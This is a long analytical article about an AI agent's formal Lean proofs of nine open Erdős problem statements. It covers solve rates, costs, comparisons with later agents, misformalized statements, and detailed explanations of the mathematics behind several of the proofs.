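| 26 (variant) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

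The basic agent solved all nine statements at least once, and on seven of them every group of ten succeeded. This surprised the team, who had chosen the more elaborate agent for the main run because simple loops of this kind had done poorly on competition problems. They attribute the improvement to better language models and the compiler's feedback.

Problem 125 is the best evidence for the full-featured agent. Adding AlphaProof alone raised the solve rate from 10 to 20 percent, and adding evolutionary search alone lowered it to zero, but the agent with both succeeded in five attempts out of ten. The sample is small, however, and if the basic and full-featured agents were equally good, a split at least as uneven as one success against five would still occur about one time in seven. Problem 152 provides statistically stronger evidence in the other direction. The basic agent succeeded in eight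 groups out of ten and the full-featured agent in one attempt out of ten, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

### What a proof cost

Tsoukalas and colleagues measure cost in dollars, at Google's public prices for the language models. For a group of independent attempts, they add up the cost of all the attempts until the first one finds a proof. AlphaProof's computing adds about $60 per problem, which they say does not change the comparison beyond the margin of error.

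Per success, the full-featured agent cost half to a fifth as much as the simpler ones on problems 125 and 138, but about twice as much on most of the other statements. The average cost of a proof ranged from less than $25 for problem 741(ii), with any agent, to several hundred dollars for problems 125 and 152. Costs also varied widely between successful attempts at the same statement, especially for 12(ii) and 152.

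With a single prover, the full-featured agent did worse than the basic agent, so the shared database seems to help only when several provers use it at once. Three or six provers were cheaper than ten on the easier statements but no better on the hardest.

All these prices exclude failed attempts. On problem 152, the full-featured agent's figure covers only its one successful attempt. If each of the nine failures cost as much, finding a proof cost ten times the published figure.

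The same gap affects DeepMind's figure for the whole project, a few hundred dollars per problem. Suppose each of the 353 searches cost $300. The total would be $105,900, or about $11,800 for each of the nine solved statements. Even that may be too low, because only the failed searches ran to the full limit of 3,000 episodes. If each failure cost $1,000 and each success $300, the total would be about $38,500 per solved statement. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that their figures omit the full cost of discovery and that finding the tractable problems took significant computing, but they do not disclose what the 344 failures cost.

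### Weaker models solved none

The team also tested the basic agent with two smaller models in place of Gemini 3.1 Pro: Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A third version gave Gemini 3.0 Flash access to AlphaProof. Each version had 100 attempts at every statement and a limit of 24 hours, and none solved any of the nine. AlphaProof alone also failed on all nine, using about 64 hours of computing on Google's specialised chips for each statement, or roughly $140 at the rate the team quotes.

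Changing the model thus mattered far more than changing the agent, although the test exaggerates the difference somewhat. The nine statements were included because an agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved them, and a smaller model might have solved one or two of the other 344. The same bias favours the full-featured agent over the basic one, since the comparison excludes any statement that only the basic agent could solve.

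### What nine solved statements can show about the other 344

The solve rates show that chance affected which nine problems the agent solved. In the comparison, the full-featured agent solved problem 152 in only one of ten attempts, yet the main run solved it with one search per statement. If ten problems each had that one-in-ten chance, a single run would solve one of them on average. The agent could therefore probably have solved some of the 344 unsolved problems in another run.

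The number of such near misses is much harder to estimate. One standard method counts each solved statement as 1 divided by its solve rate, so a statement with a 50 percent rate counts as two. For the full-featured agent, this gives about 19 solvable statements instead of nine. But ten of the 19 come from problem 152, and if the agent had solved it in three attempts out of ten, the total would be about 13. The method also assumes that the 48-hour attempts were as likely to succeed as the original searches, which had a different limit. And it is useless for statements with a chance of, say, one in a thousand, because a single run will probably solve none of them.

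The comparison also cannot show how many more statements a larger budget would solve, because its nine statements were already known to have proofs within this model's reach. Most of the other 344 may have no such proof, in which case running ten times as many episodes on them would multiply the cost by ten without solving them. Finding out would require repeated runs on the unsolved statements, and DeepMind reports none.

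### Later agents on the same statements

Two other groups have since tried the solved statements with the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, June 2026) describes an agent that uses neither AlphaProof nor an evolutionary search. The agent first writes an informal argument and tries to turn it into a Lean proof. If that fails, it plans how to break the goal into lemmas, and a language model rejects any plan whose lemmas are no easier than the goal. The agent stores the lemmas in a shared graph, so it can reuse a lemma proved for one plan in others.

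LEAP proved all nine statements without access to existing proofs or the web. Kung and colleagues note that they tested only these nine, and they report no costs or success rates. Their result confirms that more than one search method can prove these statements, but it gives no information about the other 344 problems.

In October, *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reported a more detailed rerun. Its agent, developed at Meta, is a simple loop like DeepMind's basic agent. If the checker rejects a submitted proof, a language model condenses the attempt into notes, and the agent continues from the same file. Unlike DeepMind's basic agent, h1 has tools for searching Mathlib and testing fragments of a proof.

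The team tested h1 on the six statements for which DeepMind's main text gives separate costs (12(i), 12(ii), 26, 125, 138 and 152). They made 16 attempts at each, without internet access and with the published proofs removed. The next table gives the average solve rate across the six for different numbers of attempts grouped together. A single attempt by the full-featured agent already involves ten provers.

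| Attempts per group | h1 | Basic agent | Full-featured agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 36% | 72% |
| 3 | 80% | 63% | – |
| 6 | 83% | 76% | – |
| 10 | 83% | 82% | – |

h1 proved at most five of six statements, or 83 percent, because it never proved Problem 125. All 16 attempts failed because Lean exceeded its time limit and the agent could not recover. Moalla and colleagues blame the interface between the model and Lean, so these failures are weak evidence about whether the model could have found the argument.

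On the other five statements, h1 succeeded in 82.5 percent of its single attempts, at an average of $121 per success. The full-featured agent succeeded 76 percent of the time at $317, and groups of three basic agents succeeded 75 percent of the time at $191. These averages exclude the cost of failures, following DeepMind's method. With failures included, Moalla and colleagues report that h1 cost an average of $138 per attempt, or about $167 per proof. They could not calculate this for DeepMind's agents because the costs of the failed groups are not public.

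Much of h1's advantage comes from persistence. The team compared its detailed instructions, which include not giving up because a problem is open, with one-line instructions. On the six statements, one attempt with the detailed instructions did better than six attempts with the one-line version, at the same limit of $150 per attempt. A longer search can therefore help when the agent uses the time well, at least on statements known to be solvable.

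Moalla and colleagues also ran h1 on statements from Formal Conjectures outside the nine, including a random sample of 100 conjectures that mathematicians had already settled. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to $150 per statement, h1 proved 73 of them in Lean, while DeepMind solved 2.5 percent of open Erdős problems with the same model. The comparison is rough because the model's training data may have included some of the known solutions and the sample is not limited to Erdős problems. Still, the result makes it less likely that gaps in Mathlib explain most of the 344 failures, because the same gaps would have hindered proofs of the settled conjectures.

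The team then tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on 236 statements listed as open. It settled eight of them, or 3.4 percent, including variants of Erdős problems 138 and 337. The variant of problem 138 states that the van der Waerden number W(k) grows faster than 2^k, whereas AlphaProof Nexus had proved a separate claim about differences. The success rate is only slightly higher than DeepMind's, but earlier systems had already solved some of the easier problems, which were no longer on the list.

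## Problems 138, 26 and 741: what was counted as a solution

Problems 138, 26 and 741 account for four of the nine solved statements. Only one of the four, part (ii) of problem 741, is a clear case of the agent answering an open Erdős question. For problem 138, the agent settled a side question, and for problem 26, it answered a follow-up question that Erdős had not posed. The answer to part (i) of problem 741 changed from no to yes under a different definition of "density".

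### Four questions about van der Waerden numbers

The van der Waerden number W(k) is the length at which k equally spaced integers of one colour become unavoidable in any red-and-blue colouring of 1, 2, 3 and so on. Bartel van der Waerden proved in 1927 that such a length always exists. For k = 3, the colouring

red, red, blue, blue, red, red, blue, blue

of the integers 1 to 8 avoids three equally spaced integers of one colour. There is no colour left for 9, since a red 9 would complete 1, 5, 9 and a blue 9 would complete 7, 8, 9. No other colouring gets further, so W(3) = 9, a value also found in the University of Lethbridge's *van der Waerden's Theorem*. The next values are 35, 178 and 1,132, and nobody knows W(7).

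Little is known about how fast these numbers grow. A January 2026 copy of Bloom's catalogue entry on the site primereboot gives the best general bounds: W(k) is at least a constant times 2^k and at most 2^(2^(2^(2^(2^(k+9))))). The main question of problem 138 is whether W(k)^(1/k) tends to infinity, which would mean that W(k) eventually exceeds c^k for every constant c. Erdős offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

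He also asked several related questions, and each became a separate Lean statement. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 138*, the documentation of the Lean file as it stood a few weeks before the run, lists four open claims:

- W(k)^(1/k) → ∞
- W(k+1) / W(k) → ∞
- W(k) / 2^k → ∞
- W(k+1) − W(k) → ∞

The claim about ratios is the strongest, because it implies the other three. The agent proved the claim about differences, which implies none of the others.

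### A greedy colouring

The agent showed that W(k+1) ≥ W(k) + k, so the differences grow without limit. By the definition of W(k), the integers up to W(k) − 1 can be coloured red and blue so that no k equally spaced integers share a colour. The proof starts from such a colouring and adds k more integers, one at a time. The extended colouring only has to avoid k + 1 equally spaced integers of one colour. Each new integer n becomes red, unless that would complete k + 1 equally spaced red integers, in which case it becomes blue.

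This procedure fails only if neither colour is available for n. In that case, the k terms before n are all red in a progression with some step r, and all blue in another with some step b. Each set of k terms must contain a new integer, because the original colouring has no k equally spaced integers of one colour. The terms closest to n, which are n − r and n − b, are therefore new, and since there are only k new integers, r and b are at most k − 1. The integer n − r·b is then b steps back in the red progression and r steps back in the blue one, so it would have to be both red and blue. This is impossible, so the procedure never fails.

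Starting from the eight colours above, the construction makes 9, 10 and 11 red, which shows that W(4) is at least 12. The true value is 35. The result is a weak bound on size, since adding up the inequalities gives only about k²/2, far below the known bound of 2^k. But it guarantees a minimum increase at every step. Exponential growth makes the differences large on average, but would still allow W(k) to barely increase between some neighbouring values of k.

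Tsoukalas and colleagues report that Bloom saw an immediate generalisation to forbidden progressions of different lengths for red and blue. He also asked how far such an argument goes with more than two colours.

This result does little to answer the main question. A bound that Elwyn Berlekamp proved in 1968 shows that W(20) is at least 19·2^19, or about ten million, and the greedy procedure extends a colouring of that length by 20. For W(k)^(1/k) to tend to infinity, a typical step from k to k + 1 would have to multiply the length by a factor that grows without limit.

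The agent almost certainly attempted the main question too. The Lean statement of the main question uses the same definition of W(k) as the solved variant, so difficulty explains the outcome better than formalization does, as with part (iii) of problem 12. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026), Adamczewski and Bloom chose the main question for a benchmark of hard open problems, and MathWorld still presented it as a question in late October. By then, the later run with GPT-5.6 Sol had resolved the claim about W(k)/2^k.

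### Problem 26 and a question Erdős did not ask

The original question in Problem 26 was whether, for every set A of positive integers, there is a number k ≥ 1 such that almost all integers have a divisor of the form a + k with a in A. "Almost all" here means a set of natural density 1.

The Hungarian mathematician Imre Ruzsa had answered it with a simple counterexample long before the run. One can build such a counterexample by reserving a prime q_k for each shift k and choosing the elements of A so that all but finitely many of them leave the same remainder as −k on division by q_k. For those elements, a + k is a multiple of q_k, so the multiples of these a + k together cover at most one in every q_k integers. The multiples of the finitely many remaining a + k cannot cover all the other integers, because a positive share of integers leave remainder 1 on division by q_k and by each of the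 remaining a + k.

But that share may shrink towards zero as k grows, since the number of exceptional elements can grow with k. This leaves open a weaker conjecture, which Adamczewski and Bloom attribute to Gérald Tenenbaum: if the reciprocals of a set have an infinite sum, then for every ε > 0 some shift covers all but a share ε of the integers. The condition on the reciprocals excludes sets that fail only because they are sparse. The multiples of n make up only 1/n of the integers, so a set whose reciprocals have a small sum cannot cover much. A counterexample to Tenenbaum's version must leave at least some fixed positive share of the integers uncovered under every shift.

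The agent found one for ε = 1/4. As in problem 12, it builds the set out of blocks and controls remainders with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Once J elements are in place, the next block consists of the integers R + P, R + 2P, R + 3P, ..., where P is the product of the first 10J reserved primes, all at least 29. The agent chooses R so that R + k is a multiple of q_k for every k up to 10J. It ends the block once its reciprocals sum to at least 0.1, when the sum is still below 0.2. There are infinitely many such blocks, so the sum of all the reciprocals is infinite.

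These blocks are far too long to write out. If the first block is the single number 10, the second uses the ten primes from 29 to 67, whose product is about 3.5 × 10^16. The number of elements in the second block has more than a quadrillion digits.

Now fix a shift k. It falls into the range between 10 times the number of elements before some block and 10 times the number after it. Call this the critical block. The proof bounds the share of integers covered by three groups of elements separately:

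- There are at most k/10 elements before the critical block. After the shift each exceeds k, so each covers less than 1/k of the integers, and together they cover at most 0.1.
- The reciprocals in the critical block add up to at most 0.2, and the shift only makes them smaller.
- In every later block, q_k is among the reserved primes. All the shifted elements are multiples of q_k, so they cover at most 1/29 between them.

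The total is about 0.334, well below the 0.75 that the statement requires. With smaller limits for the reciprocals and larger primes, the same construction pushes the covered share below any given positive number, for every shift at once. Tenenbaum's conjecture is therefore false, and would still be false with any positive share in place of 0.75.

### Problem 741 and the meaning of density

Erdős considered sets A for which the sumset A + A has positive density. Part (i) of problem 741 asks whether one can always split such a set into two parts, A₁ and A₂, so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ also have positive density. The agent first worked with natural density and proved that the answer is no. Bloom then observed that Erdős had probably meant upper density. The maintainers amended the statement, and the agent proved that the answer to the new version is yes.

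Its proof depends heavily on the new reading. It uses numbers M₀ < M₁ < M₂ < …, each far larger than the one before. The elements of A between M₀ and M₁ go into A₁, those between M₁ and M₂ into A₂, those between M₂ and M₃ into A₁ again, and so on. When N = M₃, nearly all the integers up to N lie between M₂ and M₃, where the elements of A go into A₁, and when N = M₄, nearly all lie between M₃ and M₄, where they go into A₂.

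If A has positive upper density, this is nearly enough. One chooses the M's among the values of N for which A contains at least a share c of the integers up to N. Each part then keeps most of that share at every second M. Its sumset is at least as dense as the part, because adding one fixed element of the part to each of its elements gives as many sums as the part has elements.

The harder case is a set A of density zero whose sumset is dense, like the integers with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 4 together with their doubles. Suppose all the elements of A₂ up to N are at most K. Any sum up to N that involves A₂ then has at most K + 1 possibilities for that element and at most |A ∩ [1, N]| for the other one, which gives

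|(A + A) ∩ [1, N]| ≤ |(A₁ + A₁) ∩ [1, N]| + (K + 1) · |A ∩ [1, N]|.

Since A has density zero, the last term is a negligible fraction of N once N is large enough compared with K. The agent chooses the next M large enough for this to hold, so almost all the sums up to M must come from A₁ alone. At the following M, the roles are reversed.

The same split does not work for lower density. A₁ has no elements between M₁ and M₂, so A₁ + A₁ has none between 2M₁ and M₂, and its share of the integers up to M₂ is close to zero. The two parts can alternate for upper density because it depends only on the most favourable values of N. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the lower-density reading of the problem remains open, although the catalogue now marks problem 741 as solved.

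Part (ii), which doesn't involve densities, asks for a basis A of order 2 that cannot be split into two parts whose sumsets both have bounded gaps. The agent's set contains every positive integer outside certain intervals, plus one integer inside each interval. Interval k runs from 5.5 · 100^k to 11 · 100^k + k, and the one integer included from it is 10 · 100^k. For k = 2, the interval runs from 55,000 to 110,002, and the included integer is 100,000.

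With 0 allowed as a summand, every integer is still a sum of two elements. An integer outside the zones is itself plus 0. Each integer in the zone up to 109,998 is the sum of two nearly equal numbers, both below 55,000 and above the previous zone. Each of the last four integers in the zone is 100,000 plus a number close to 10,000.

But any sum of two elements of A that equals 110,000, 110,001 or 110,002 must include the survivor, 100,000. The larger summand is at least 55,000, so it lies in the zone, where 100,000 is the only element. The sumset of whichever part of A does not contain 100,000 therefore misses all three integers. In the same way, for each zone k, the sumset of one of the parts misses k + 1 consecutive integers. This must happen to the same part for infinitely many k, so the gaps in its sumset grow without bound.

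The proofs of both parts of problem 741 use scales so far apart that they hardly affect one another. So do the proofs of both parts of problem 12, the variant of problem 26 and, in a different form, problem 125. In all six, the agent could make the next scale as large as it needed, so the proofs avoid the delicate estimates that many problems in number theory require.

### Unexpected proofs as a test of the statement

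Problem 125 went through the same correction as part (i) of problem 741. The agent first found a proof for natural density, the maintainers changed the wording to lower density, and the agent then proved the new version. The answer to problem 125 stayed the same, because a set with lower density zero cannot have positive natural density.

An ambiguous word is only one way for a formal statement to go wrong. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Conjectures*, report 291 corrected misformalizations in the repository and sort them by where the fault lay:

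| Source of the error | Corrected cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into Lean | 252 | A definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd, including the infinitely many zeros beyond its degree, so no polynomial qualified. |
| Convention left unstated in the source | 23 | An inequality was meant only for sufficiently large N. |
| Error in the source itself | 16 | Problem 728 lacked an upper limit on a + b. |

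Problem 728 asks for integers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, with a + b larger than n by at least a constant multiple of log n. Without an upper limit on a and b, a = b = n works for every large n, so the problem is trivial. Unstated meanings, such as which kind of density is intended, belong in the middle row.

DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof on the whole repository, and Firsching and colleagues write that the proofs and disproofs it finds mostly expose misformalizations. A missing condition often leaves an easy counterexample, and an impossible condition makes a claim vacuously true, whereas a correctly stated open problem has usually withstood at least some attempts to solve it. Even a small share of faulty statements would therefore produce a large share of the proofs. If 5 percent of the 353 statements had contained an error that made them easy, the agent would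 have settled about 18 faulty statements along with its nine real successes, and about two thirds of its results would have been for misstated problems.

The figure of nine therefore depends heavily on the expert check after each proof. Failures receive no comparable check. A search that ends without a proof does not reveal an error that makes the statement harder or leaves it equally hard, so some of the 344 unsolved statements may still differ from what Erdős meant.

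Like the Lean code, the English text can contain errors. In the file for problem 138, a comment credits Berlekamp with the bound W(p+1) ≥ p^(2^p) for primes p, while the Lean line below it correctly has p·2^p. The comment's version fails for p = 2, where it would make W(3) at least 16. The summary table of Tsoukalas and colleagues says that the basis in part (ii) of problem 741 has parts whose sumsets always have bounded gaps, which is the opposite of what the agent proved.

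### Nine statements, seven problems

Of the seven problems behind the nine statements, Adamczewski and Bloom consider four unambiguously resolved: 26, 125, 152 and 846.

| Problem | Statements proved | Status of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | Open, because part (iii) remains |
| 26 | 1 | Resolved; Ruzsa had answered the original question |
| 125 | 1 | Resolved |
| 138 | 1 | Open, because the agent proved only a variant |
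| 152 | 1 | Resolved |
| 741 | 2 | Marked as solved, with upper density in part (i) |
| 846 | 1 | Resolved |

Adamczewski and Bloom include problem 26 because refuting Tenenbaum's weaker conjecture is a stronger result than refuting the original. But the original question was no longer open in February 2026. Counting only questions that the agent was the first to answer would exclude problem 26 and leave three, or four if one accepts the upper-density reading of problem 741.

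A success rate per problem also needs a denominator smaller than 353, because some of the 353 statements are variants of the same problem. A random sample by Firsching and colleagues gives a rough idea of the overlap. They drew 100 statements from the 1,029 open ones in a version of the repository that also covers other sources, and these came from 88 files. A file normally holds one problem with all its variants.

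Of the 4,950 pairs of statements in the sample, about 12 shared a file, or one in roughly 400. An open statement therefore shares its file with about 2.5 others on average. If all files were equally large, the 353 statements would cover about 100 problems. But some files are large and others contain a single open statement. Averaging over statements gives the large files too much weight, so the true number of problems is probably well above 100. If the whole list had the same ratio of problems to statements as the solved ones, seven to nine, the number of problems would be about 275.

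| Distinct problems among the 353 statements | Rate if all seven count | Rate if four count |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| 200 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| 275 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 353 (upper limit) | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The rate stays between 1 and 4 percent for most plausible denominators. The published 2.5 percent is therefore a fair indication of scale, but its decimal place is meaningful only as a share of statements, not of problems.

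For nine successes in 353 trials, the standard 95 percent confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 1.3 to 4.8 percent. It assumes that the 353 statements are independent random draws from a larger population. But problems that are easy to state in Lean are more likely to be in the repository, so the interval is not a reliable guide to the 850 or more catalogue entries that had no Lean statement. The outcomes are not independent either, since a proof of part (ii) of problem 12 also settles part (i).

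The interval, about 5 to 17 statements, also doesn't show how much a second run would differ from the first, because it is calculated as if every statement had the same 2.5 percent chance of being proved. DeepMind's later tests suggest that the chances are very unequal. The full-featured agent's solve rates on the nine statements add up to 7.2, so a second run would probably prove about seven of them again, and perhaps a few of the other 344.

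## Problems 846 and 152: little-studied questions with short answers

Problems 846 and 152 give only limited support to the explanation that the agent solved obscure problems, though they look like its best cases. Shortly before the run, Bloom's catalogue listed no earlier paper on either question, and both proofs fit on a page or two. But a theorem published in 2023 already implied the answer to problem 846, and several equally neglected problems related to 152 stayed unsolved.

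### Turning edges into points

Suppose that, for some fixed ε > 0, any n points of an infinite set in the plane include at least εn with no three on a line. Problem 846 is whether the set must then be a union of finitely many sets, none of which contains three points on a line. The converse is true. If a set is a union of m such sets, any n of its points include at least n/m with no three on a line, because one of the m sets contains that many of them. primereboot's *Problem #846*, a January 2026 copy of the catalogue entry, attributes the question to Erdős, Jaroslav Nešetřil and Vojtěch Rödl. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 846* needs only a few short definitions to state it in Lean.

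The agent answered no, with a set built from a graph. It takes infinitely many numbers as vertices, joins every two of them by an edge, and turns the edge between a and b into the point

P(a, b) = (a + b, a² + ab + b²).

If three edges form a triangle with vertices a, b and c, their points lie on a line of slope a + b + c. For example, the vertices 1, 2 and 4 give the points (3, 7), (5, 21) and (6, 28), which all lie on the line y = 7x − 14.

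The formula has a geometric meaning. Each number t corresponds to the point (t, t², t³) on a curve in space. The step from the point for a to the point for b is (b − a) times (1, a + b, a² + ab + b²), so P(a, b) gives the direction of the line that joins them. The three corners of a triangle lie in one plane, and the directions within a plane correspond to points on a single line.

The agent also had to make sure that no other three edges give points on a line. When the vertices are small whole numbers, some do. For example, the edges 1–5, 5–6 and 2–3 do not form a triangle, yet their points (6, 31), (11, 91) and (5, 19) lie on a line of slope 12. The agent avoided this by using the vertices 100^(4^n), each the fourth power of the one before. Three points lie on a line exactly when a certain polynomial in the vertices of their edges equals zero. These vertices are so far apart that, unless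 the edges form a triangle, the polynomial's leading term outweighs all the others combined and the polynomial cannot be zero.

Avoiding three points on a line now means avoiding triangles, and two standard facts about graphs complete the proof:

- **Any n edges include at least n/2 without a triangle.** Divide the vertices into two groups, and move a vertex to the other group whenever more than half of its edges stay inside its own. Each move increases the number of edges between the groups, so the process ends, and at least n/2 edges then run between them. These edges contain no triangle, because two of its three vertices would have to be in the same group.
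- **No colouring of all the edges with finitely many colours avoids a triangle of a single colour.** This is a case of Ramsey's theorem. Any vertex has infinitely many edges of one colour, say red. If a red edge joins two of their far ends, it completes a red triangle. Otherwise the edges among the far ends use one colour fewer, and the same argument applies to them until no colours remain.

The first fact gives the property in the question with ε = 1/2. The second shows that the set is not a finite union of sets with no three points on a line, since such a union would give a colouring with no single-coloured triangle.

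### A theorem from the problem next door

An internal OpenAI model found the same proof independently. *On infinite sets with no 3 on a line* (Putterman, Sawhney and Valiant, 2026) presents it with the same formula for the points. The vertices in the OpenAI version are real numbers that satisfy no polynomial equation with integer coefficients, which rules out coincidences without requiring fast growth.

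Sawhney, a Columbia mathematician, had suspected that some open Erdős problems already had published solutions, and this one nearly did. When Putterman and colleagues showed their proof to Rödl, one of the three people who posed the question, he replied that the result follows from a theorem he had published with two co-authors.

That theorem, from *Colouring versus density in integers and Hales-Jewett cubes* (Reiher, Rödl and Sales, 2023), concerns points in a high-dimensional space whose coordinates are all 1, 2 or 3. For every r, it gives a finite set of such points that always has three points of the same colour on a line when coloured with r colours. Yet from any selection of points in the set, one can choose almost two thirds of them with no three on a line. Projecting the set onto a plane in a generic direction preserves the lines of three points and creates no new ones. The projected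 sets for r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, placed so that no further lines of three points arise, together answer problem 846.

This counterexample is slightly better than the agent's. Two thirds is the limit, because the share is at most two thirds for any three points on a line. The share for the agent's set cannot be much more than one half, because a triangle-free subgraph of a large complete graph contains at most about half of the graph's edges. The projection was not new either. *On the number of points in general position in the plane* (2017) describes Zoltán Füredi's earlier use of it on a related question about points and lines.

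Reiher and colleagues wrote their paper to answer a related question, problem 847 in Bloom's catalogue, which is about equally spaced integers instead of points on a line. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 847* cites the paper. The January copy of entry 846 refers readers to 847 but cites no literature, and nobody on the site had connected the paper to problem 846 before the AI proofs appeared.

The new proof is still useful because it is far shorter than the older route and gives a better bound for the finite version of the question. If k points have the agent's property with ε = 1/2, repeatedly removing half of the remaining points, chosen so that no three are on a line, divides them into about log k such sets. Putterman and colleagues show that at least a constant times log k / log log k sets are sometimes necessary, and leave the gap between the two bounds as a new question.

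### Why many sums must be isolated

Since no two pairs in a Sidon set have the same sum, a Sidon set with n elements has n(n + 1)/2 sums. Problem 152 asks whether the number of isolated sums, those with no other sum directly above or below them, must grow without limit as n grows. The agent proved that there are at least

(n² − 100n − 16) / 16

of them. The bound is useless up to n = 100, but for large n it guarantees that about an eighth of all sums are isolated. It also confirms a stronger guess in the catalogue, that the number is at least a constant times n². Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 152* lists this as a separate theorem, which the agent also proved.

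The proof compares sums with differences. If two sums are k apart, say a + b + k = c + d, then (a − c) + k = d − b, so two differences are also k apart. In the Sidon set {1, 3, 6, 7}, for example, the sums 1 + 7 = 8 and 3 + 6 = 9 are 1 apart. Rearranging 1 + 7 + 1 = 3 + 6 gives four pairs of differences that are also 1 apart: −5 and −4, −2 and −1, 1 and 2, and 4 and 5. In general, there are four times as many pairs of differences k apart as pairs of sums k apart, up to an error of at most a constant times n.

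A Sidon set with n elements has about n² differences, because each nonzero difference arises only once. At most n² differences can have another difference exactly k above them, so at most about n²/4 sums, or half of them, can have another sum exactly k above them. This limit holds for every k, and applying it to k = 1, 2 and 3 is enough to show that many sums are isolated.

Suppose that nearly every sum had a neighbour. The limit for distance 1 allows this only if the sums come in separate pairs, s and s + 1, and nearly every difference has another difference 1 above it. Nearly every difference then also has others 2 and 3 above it, so half of the sums must have another sum 2 above them. Since the sums come in pairs, almost every pair must be followed by one missing integer and then the next pair. But then nearly every sum has another sum 3 above it, which is impossible because at most half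 of them can.

The agent's proof turns this into an exact count. For a finite set X of integers, let N₁, N₂ and N₃ be the numbers of pairs at distances 1, 2 and 3, let I be the number of isolated elements, and let V be the number of elements with neighbours on both sides. Then

- I + 2N₁ = |X| + V
- 4N₁ + N₃ ≤ 3|X| + 2N₂
- 2N₂ ≤ N₃ + 2V + 2I

The inequality in the middle follows from checking every pattern that X can form on four consecutive integers. The agent applies it to the differences and uses the factor of four to turn it into a statement about sums. The other two lines, applied to the sums, then eliminate everything except I, leaving

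16·I ≥ 8 · (number of sums) − 3 · (number of differences) − 100n,

apart from a small constant. With at least n²/2 sums and at most n² differences, the right-hand side is at least 4n² − 3n² − 100n, which gives the bound.

Every step is elementary, and Lean can check it without advanced theory. But the full-featured agent succeeded in only one of ten later attempts, which suggests that finding the right combination of inequalities was not routine.

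### Earlier work on sums of Sidon sets

On 6 December 2025, Bloom's entry for problem 152 listed no prize, no earlier papers and no Lean statement. Someone must have written the Lean statement in the two months before the run.

Related questions had received more attention. Erdős, András Sárközy and Vera Sós had studied how the sums of a Sidon set are distributed. *Sumsets of Sidon sets* (Ruzsa, 1996) improved their bounds on the longest run of consecutive sums and the longest gap between sums. Specialists had therefore thought about sums that lie next to each other, although neither problem is the same as counting isolated sums.

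Erdős, Sárközy and Sós seem to have come very close to an answer in the proof of a theorem they published in 1994. Liu's short note *Erdős #153* (May 2026) uses a bound from that proof, which it credits Bloom with extracting in the discussion of problem 152. The bound is that at most 2n^(3/2) pairs of sums lie at any given distance. Since there are about n²/2 sums, almost all of them would be isolated in a large Sidon set, compared with one in eight in the agent's result.

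But the bound cannot be correct as Liu states it. Ruzsa notes that some Sidon sets have about √N elements up to N and therefore about N/2 sums. All these sums are at most 2N, so the average gap between them is at most about 4. Liu's bound would make almost all the gaps larger than 100 once the set is large enough. The note, whose argument Liu developed with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, is therefore not evidence that the 1994 paper nearly solved problem 152.

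### Counting earlier papers

Bloom favours obscurity as an explanation for many of AI's successes. In a paper, he and Adamczewski write that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure, that mathematicians had forgotten them until Bloom's website made them popular, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. They make an exception for problems 90, 146 and 183, which were famous and had been the subject of many papers. Quanta Magazine likewise calls the AI solution of problem 90 innovative, because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. AlphaProof Nexus solved none of these three problems.

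The table shows how much attention its seven problems had received, counting only papers on the question that the agent settled and excluding the paper that posed it. A problem marked "None known" may still have a paper that nobody has connected with it.

| Problem | Year | Prize | Earlier papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1970 | none known for the infinite version | 3 |
| 26 (variant) | 1995 | none known | none known |
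| 125 | 1996 | none known | 2 |
| 138 (variant) | 1981 | none known ($500 for the main question) | none known |
| 152 | 1994 | none | none known |
| 741 | 1994 | none known | none known |
| 846 | 1992 | none known | none on this question, but one implies the answer |

For comparison, the next table shows the first seven open problems with a Lean statement in Bloom's list of Sidon-set problems, as of 6 December 2025. Unless someone settled them in the following two months, DeepMind's run included all seven, and the agent solved none of them. The last column counts the papers with partial or closely related results that each problem's entry cites.

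| Problem | Question, in brief | Prize | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | For any set, do at least about √N integers up to N fail to be a sum of two elements in exactly one way? | none | 1 |
| 30 | Does the largest Sidon set up to N have √N elements, with an error smaller than any power of N? | $1,000 | 6 |
| 39 | Can an infinite Sidon set have nearly √N elements up to every large N? | $500 | 2 |
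| 41 | If all sums of three elements differ, must the set sometimes have far fewer than N^(1/3) elements up to N? | $500 | 2 |
| 42 | For every Sidon set up to a large N, is there another of a given size that shares no nonzero difference with it? | none | 0 |
| 44 | Can one extend every finite Sidon set to one that is almost as large as possible? | none | 0 |
| 155 | For fixed k and large N, does the largest Sidon set gain at most one element when N grows by k? | none | 0 |

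Five of the seven solved problems have no known earlier paper, compared with three of the seven unsolved ones. That fits the obscurity explanation, but a difference at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 30 percent of the time. The comparison is also biased toward that explanation. Sidon sets are one of the most studied topics in the catalogue, so the typical unsolved problem has probably received less attention than the seven compared here. Two of the solved statements are also variants, which attract fewer papers than a main question.

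The groups differ more clearly in prizes. Three of the unsolved problems carry one, but none of the problems the agent settled is known to have had one. Erdős set the amounts partly by how hard he thought a problem was, so the difference may reflect difficulty more than obscurity.

Problems 42, 44 and 155 are the most informative because they come from the same field as problem 152, and their entries cite no papers and offer no prizes. If neglect were enough to make a problem solvable, the agent should have had a good chance with them too. Visitors to the website can mark a problem as difficult or tractable, but problem 152 and the seven in the sample had only one such mark among them, too few to give an independent prediction. It came from a visitor who considered the $1,000 problem tractable.

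### Three kinds of obscurity

Problem 152 is obscure because few people have tried it, and the same is probably true of problem 741 and the variants of problems 26 and 138. Published papers are only a rough measure of how many people have tried a problem, since mathematicians rarely write up failed attempts. But specialists had published partial results on problems 12 and 125, so the agent also succeeded on problems that people had already worked on.

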